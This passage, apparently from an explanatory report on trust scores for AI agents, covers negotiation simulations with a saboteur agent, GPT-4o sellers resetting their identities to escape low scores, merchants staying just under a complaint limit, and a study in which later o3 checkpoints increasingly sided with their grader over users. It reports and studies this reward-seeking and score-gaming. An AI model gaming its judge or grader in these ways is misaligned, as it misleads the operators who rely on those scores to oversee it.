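Gemini formed the most accurate scores but gained less from them. In groups with two stubborn negotiators, about 90% of its failed projects included a deal that would have satisfied every honest agent. The deal failed because one honest agent held out for something better and voted against it along with the saboteur. The agents who held out usually knew whom to distrust, but they almost never noticed that their own vote would decide the outcome. Software could have warned them, or taken away the saboteur's vote and lowered the number of votes needed to pass a deal.

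DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the reasoning version of GPT-5.4-Mini reached agreement on more than 94% of projects without any scores. Trust scores may therefore matter less for some newer models, at least when they face a single saboteur.

### Would deployed agents try to manage their scores?

An agent could raise its trust score by behaving better, or by learning what the judge rewards and doing that instead. The simulations provide some evidence of the second. GPT-4o sellers reset their identities, but their prompt included an instruction to maximise profit and listed the reset as an option. Yang and colleagues' merchants tried to stay just under the complaint limit because the experimenters told them to. Neither result shows that an agent with an ordinary task would start managing its score without such encouragement.

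Training might create that tendency. Many developers use reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model trained this way might learn to do the task well, or to look for whatever the grader rewards. The two are hard to tell apart because graders usually reward what users want.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to test whether a model follows the wishes of its grader or those of its user or developer. If a model learns that its grader prefers one style of code and then starts to write in that style, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may assume that users prefer the style too. The researchers therefore train the model on invented documents in which the grader wants one thing and the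 user or developer wants another, and then observe whose wishes it follows. Because the model's beliefs come from training and not from the prompt, it has less reason to suspect a test.

They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often than earlier ones.

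This gives limited support to the worry about trust scores. A judge that scores an agent's conduct resembles a grader, so a model that has learned to look for what a grader rewards might treat the judge the same way. But the study covers one training run of a model that newer ones have surpassed, and safety training might reduce the effect. It also measured loyalty to a grader during training, whereas a trust score affects what an agent may do after deployment. Yang and colleagues' merchants mostly behaved as before after seeing such a score fall.

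The risk would be much greater if a developer used trust scores as a reward in training. The agent would then learn directly to satisfy the judge, even when the judge is wrong, and a high score would become weaker evidence of good conduct. Operators should keep trust scores separate from training rewards, and could use the same contrastive method to check for the problem. They would teach a copy of the agent that the trust judge rewards something its users do not want, then see whether it follows the judge or the users.
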